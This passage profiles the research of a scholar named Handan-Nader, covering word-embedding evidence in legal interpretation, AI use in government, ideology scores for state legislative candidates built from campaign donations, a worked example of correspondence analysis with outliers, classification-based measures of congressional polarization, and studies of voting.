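In *Corpus Enigmas and Contradictory Linguistics* (2024), Henderson, Ho, Handan-Nader and others warn that such collections may reflect how elites use words, which may differ from how the public does. They also show that the results are sensitive to modeling choices, and they expect this problem to get worse as courts move from counting words to machine learning.

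If two sides in a lawsuit disagree over which of two meanings is closer to a word, GloVe-V can show whether the texts contain enough evidence to tell. But it cannot make a collection of newspapers and novels representative of ordinary speech, and a narrow margin of error might give a judge too much confidence in the wrong texts. Henderson and colleagues propose stricter rules for admitting such evidence and more chance for the opposing side to test it. These changes seem the better safeguard, since an opponent can challenge the choice of texts as well as the arithmetic.

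### Her views on AI in government

Other people wrote much of RegLab's extensive work on AI in government. Ho co-wrote *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report on federal agencies, but Handan-Nader (2026) does not list it among her publications. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran RegLab's Colorado trial of an AI tool for unemployment claims without her and reported it in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. Ho wrote *The Law of Evaluation*, on the law of testing AI systems, with other co-authors. Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Ho wrote the November 2026 brief on evaluating AI in public services, according to Stanford HAI's *Government, Public Administration* page.

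Most of her public statements about machine learning date from the livestock project, years before she joined NYU's generative AI group, and concern programs that sort images. In 2019 she told De Witte that machine learning could take over rote tasks and free people for harder ones, such as judging a farm's environmental hazards. She also praised open-source tools, which she said let researchers who can program "stand on the shoulders of giants".

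Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu are more cautious in their chapter. They point out that a program can find a farm without showing that the farm caused any harm, or that a warning letter or inspection was worth its cost. They want agencies to pilot and evaluate such systems before relying on them, much as Handan-Nader did with restaurant grades. They also expect old software, a shortage of skilled staff and distrust of remote images to slow adoption; one town restricted the use of satellite "sweeps" in place of field inspections. They respond to this distrust by arguing that agencies can never inspect everything and must choose where to look first, and that a program can help them choose without being right every time.

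## What does she study in American elections and Congress?

Handan-Nader's political research is mostly about how far apart the two parties are and how elections contribute to the gap. Most evidence on this comes from roll calls, the recorded votes of legislators, which exist only for people who won a seat. The political scientists Shor and McCarty, for example, have measured polarization in all fifty state legislatures from 1996 to 2020 and confirmed its long rise. But researchers also need the positions of losing candidates to tell whether voters preferred the more extreme candidates or had nobody else to vote for.

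### Scoring candidates who never cast a vote

Adam Bonica, a Stanford political scientist, proposed in 2014 that researchers could estimate a candidate's ideology from campaign contributions. This method can include losing candidates, who have no voting record. His public database, *Database on Ideology, Money in Politics, and Elections*, includes scores that use machine learning to predict how congressional candidates would vote. Handan-Nader, Andrew Myers and Andrew Hall applied the idea to state legislatures.

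The researchers started with candidates who won, because winners later cast votes that reveal their positions. They trained a program to identify which donors tended to support which kinds of future legislator, then used it to predict how the losers would have voted, given who had funded them.

Suppose positions run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). A nurses' association has funded candidates who averaged −0.6 once in office, and a law firm has funded candidates who averaged −0.2. A crude prediction for a losing candidate who drew equally on both would be −0.4. The real program had to learn how well support from each donor predicts a candidate's position, using nearly 44 million contributions over three decades.

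SIEPR's *The roots of legislative polarization* explains that the researchers trained the program only on the money that incumbents received when they first ran. This keeps the comparison with newcomers fair, because many groups give to sitting legislators to gain access to them, whatever their politics, and newcomers seldom receive such money.

Myers told SIEPR that donors, especially sophisticated ones, know a lot about candidates and give largely according to ideology. This is more convincing for trade unions than for a candidate's relatives. The method also assumes that losing candidates would have voted like winners with similar donors, which nobody can check directly because the losers never took office.

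### Who runs and who wins

In *Polarization and State Legislative Elections*, Handan-Nader, Myers and Hall (2022) studied more than 84,000 candidates from 1992 to 2020. They found that the people running for state legislatures had become much more polarized. More extreme candidates had a modest advantage in contested primaries, and it had doubled in the past decade. More moderate candidates' advantage in contested general elections had shrunk to nearly zero.

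The three researchers have since revised that last result, so anyone who cites the 2022 paper to claim that moderates have lost their advantage is relying on an outdated estimate. A later version of the paper covers 2000 to 2022 and uses new measures based on both contributions and roll-call votes. It finds that moderates still have a meaningful advantage in contested general elections, though it has declined somewhat. It still finds that the candidate pool has polarized substantially and that primaries favour more extreme candidates.

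The revised results resemble an earlier finding about Congress. Hall and Snyder found that extreme candidates did slightly better in congressional primaries, but moderates did better in general elections by enough to offset that advantage. The winners were, if anything, slightly more moderate than the losers.

Legislatures can still polarize while moderates keep winning. Suppose that two conservatives at 0.3 and 0.5 compete for a seat, and the more moderate one wins. Twenty years later the candidates are at 0.6 and 0.8, and again the more moderate one wins. Voters have the same preference as before, but their legislator has moved from 0.3 to 0.6. This makes the change in who runs the paper's most important finding, and it supports an argument that Hall had made in a 2019 book, *Who Wants to Run?*

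Voters often have little choice. In the 2022 data, the winner's margin was under 20 percentage points in only about a fifth of general elections, and even a 19-point margin is hardly close. Nearly 15 percent of candidates faced no opponent in either the primary or the general election. Democrats held most of the safe seats from 1992 to 2010, and Republicans have held more of them since.

Moderates did somewhat better in years without a presidential race. Hall and his co-authors suggest that many people vote for a party without knowing much about its candidate, and that the smaller electorate in non-presidential years is better informed. Extreme Republicans lost more of the vote in general elections than extreme Democrats did.

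The paper compares candidates rather than running an experiment. Extreme candidates may also be more energetic, or may run in districts where their party expects to lose. So the paper is better evidence of who wins than of how many votes a candidate would gain by moving to the centre.

Hall concludes that states should encourage more moderates to run. His earlier research found that higher legislative salaries attract moderates. Handan-Nader told SIEPR that other researchers could use the scores to follow candidates from state to federal office and see where extremism increases, since most members of Congress start as state legislators.

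### Correspondence analysis, by hand

Contribution records make an awkward table because, with a row for each donor and a column for each candidate, nearly every cell is zero and many donors give to only one person. Handan-Nader's solo work on correspondence analysis concerns tables like this, whatever data they contain.

Abdi and Williams (2022), in *Correspondence Analysis*, describe the method as a way to turn a table of non-negative numbers into two sets of scores, one for the rows and one for the columns. Imagine two groups of donors, teachers and builders, who make 80 contributions to two candidates:

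| Donors | Adams | Baker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Builders | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If donors had no preferences, each cell would hold 20 contributions. Correspondence analysis measures how far each cell departs from that expectation, using the standardized residual

sᵢⱼ = (pᵢⱼ − rᵢcⱼ) / √(rᵢcⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the cell's share of all contributions, rᵢ is its row's share and cⱼ is its column's share. For teachers and Adams, pᵢⱼ is 30/80, or 0.375, and the row and column shares are both 0.5. The residual is (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.25. It is also 0.25 for builders and Baker, and −0.25 in the other two cells.

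The method then uses a standard technique called singular value decomposition to break the table of residuals into simpler patterns, strongest first. Each pattern gives every row and column a score. This small table has only one pattern, with teachers and Adams at one end and builders and Baker at the other. Its strength, called inertia, is the sum of the squared residuals, 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. In real contribution data, a researcher hopes the strongest pattern runs from the political left to the political right.

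### How one contribution can take over the map

Now suppose a dentist makes a single contribution, to a third candidate, Clark, who has no other donors. The new cell, its row and its column each have a share of 1/81, so the cell's residual is (1/81 − 1/6,561) / (1/81), or about 0.99.

That one contribution produces a new pattern with an inertia of 1, the highest possible and four times that of the split between teachers and builders. This pattern is now the strongest, and it separates the dentist and Clark from everyone else. Adams and Baker have identical scores on it, although their donors differ sharply. The real political division now ranks second, and if there were a few hundred such pairs of donor and candidate, it would rank below all of them.

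Handan-Nader studies this kind of data in *Correspondence Analysis on Sparse Bipartite Graphs with Hyper-specialization* (2026). A bipartite graph is a network with two kinds of members, such as donors and candidates, and links only between members of different kinds. It is sparse if most of the possible links are missing. Hyper-specialization occurs when a member, like the dentist, has very few links and they lead to unusual places. She had worked on the subject for some years, and in 2023 she presented at a conference in Bonn on correspondence analysis and related methods.

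As a doctoral student, Handan-Nader listed her research on the method on her website under an earlier title that referred to "influential outliers". Some specialists dispute that outliers have much influence. *The Contributions of Rare Objects in Correspondence Analysis* (2013) uses several data sets, with ecology as the main example, to argue that the usual complaint about rare species is "generally unfounded". Rare species often lie far out on the map, but their low weight offsets the distance. Greenacre's *Tying up the loose ends in simple correspondence analysis* also refers to the "lack of influence" of outliers.

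The small table shows when each side is right. A row's contribution to the total inertia is its weight times its squared distance from the average row. If the dentist gives to Adams, who has many other donors, the weight is 1/81 and the squared distance is about 0.98. The contribution is then 0.012 out of a total of about 0.26, too small to matter much. If the dentist gives to Clark, the weight is the same but the squared distance is 80, so the contribution is 0.99. Rare donors therefore do little harm when they support popular candidates, but they do more when they and rare candidates are linked mainly to each other. This is more likely in a large, sparse network than in a well-filled table of species.

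Statisticians have proposed several remedies for outliers. Riani, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Robust correspondence analysis*, fit the method to a specified proportion of the data and systematically delete outlying rows. *Correspondence analysis* (2024) offers a gentler algorithm that reduces the contribution of individual cells and keeps the rest of the row and column in the analysis. This helps when a row has other information worth keeping, but the dentist's row has none, and removing it would leave Clark with no donors.

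No adjustment can place Clark between Adams and Baker, because the table contains nothing that connects Clark to either of them. A researcher could look for other information, as Shen, Bail and Volfovsky (2026) did for a different network in *Enhancing joint ideal point estimation strategies with Twitter social networks*. They found that standard methods gave inconsistent political positions for Twitter users between 2017 and 2022, and added the text of users' posts to the network data to improve the estimates.

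### Guessing a member's party

Because all members of Congress vote, researchers can estimate their positions without relying on donors, but they disagree about how to measure polarization from those votes. The standard scores, DW-NOMINATE, place members on a line from about −1 to 1, with those who vote alike close together. Good Authority's *Polarization is real and asymmetric* defines moderates as members with scores between −0.25 and 0.25, and counts only about 6 percent of representatives and 13 percent of senators in the 2011–2012 Congress as moderates. Researchers usually measure polarization as the distance between the average Democrat's score and the average Republican's.

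Handan-Nader proposed another approach in a working paper, *A classification approach to measuring partisan polarization in Congress*. In a classification approach, a program predicts each member's party from their behaviour. The more accurate its predictions, the more polarized the chamber. The program will do little better than chance if Democrats and Republicans behave alike, and will nearly always be right if they act as two solid blocs.

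This can give a different answer from distance. Take two imaginary chambers of ten members, with a program that guesses "Democrat" for any score below zero:

| Chamber | Democrats' scores | Republicans' scores | Gap between averages | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | All −0.1 | All 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 of 10 |
| South | −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, −0.3 | 1.08 | 8 of 10 |

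South is more than five times as polarized as North when measured by distance, but North is more polarized when measured by classification because its parties never overlap. A bill could get support from both parties in South, but it would split North's parties even though they hardly disagree.

Peterson and Spirling (2018), in *Classification Accuracy as a Substantive Quantity of Interest*, had already used a program's accuracy to measure polarization in parliamentary systems like Britain's. Members there vote with their party so reliably that their votes reveal little about their own views.

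The Context's *Partisan polarization* separates bloc voting from ideological distance and cites a 2024 work by Handan-Nader, presumably this paper, among several measures that show bloc voting has risen. Simple counts show the same trend. When party leaders disagreed, members voted with their own party about 60 percent of the time in the 1950s to 1970s, more than 80 percent by the 1990s, and more than 90 percent recently.

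Her working paper is not among the publications in her March 2026 CV.

Researchers disagreed over such measures before her paper. Clinton, Katznelson and Lapinski (2016) use the same partisan definition of polarization as the NOMINATE project but warn that polarization is not easy to define. *Party Polarization in Congress* (2009) criticizes scores based on positions along a line and instead treats Congress as a network in which two members have a stronger tie the more often they vote the same way. Its measure, modularity, is high when ties are strong within groups and weak between them. The paper presents evidence that modularity helps predict when a chamber's majority will change hands.

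Classification accuracy cannot rise once a program identifies every member's party correctly, even if the parties move further apart. Both approaches, when they use roll calls, also depend on which votes take place. If leaders stop scheduling bills that both parties like, the parties will look more divided even if no member has changed position. Bloc voting is probably the more useful measure for explaining why bills fail, but it is much less informative about how different the parties' policies would be.

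### Three studies of voting

Handan-Nader has also co-written three papers about voting. One, published in *Science Advances* in 2021, used a natural experiment from the 2020 election to study absentee voting. In Texas and Indiana, only people aged 65 and over could vote absentee without giving a reason. The researchers compared 65-year-olds with 64-year-olds, who should be similar in other ways. The 65-year-olds voted absentee more often, but their overall turnout was nearly the same, and the easier rule did not substantially help Democrats. People in their sixties already vote at high rates, so the result may not hold for younger people.

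The other 2021 paper assesses the neighbour-to-neighbour turnout programme in Virginia. The state elects its legislature in odd-numbered years, when no presidential or regular congressional race draws people to the polls, so such a programme has more potential voters to persuade than it would in a presidential year.

The 2024 paper tests whether people steal and return mail ballots addressed to the dead. Washington state sends a ballot to every registered voter, which creates many opportunities for this kind of fraud. The researchers matched the state's voting records with death records. Among about 4.5 million people recorded as voting from 2011 to 2018, they found 14 whose ballots might have come in suspiciously long after their deaths, or about one in 320,000. Some of these may be clerical errors or different people who share a name and birth date. The match could not detect ballots stolen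 from living voters.
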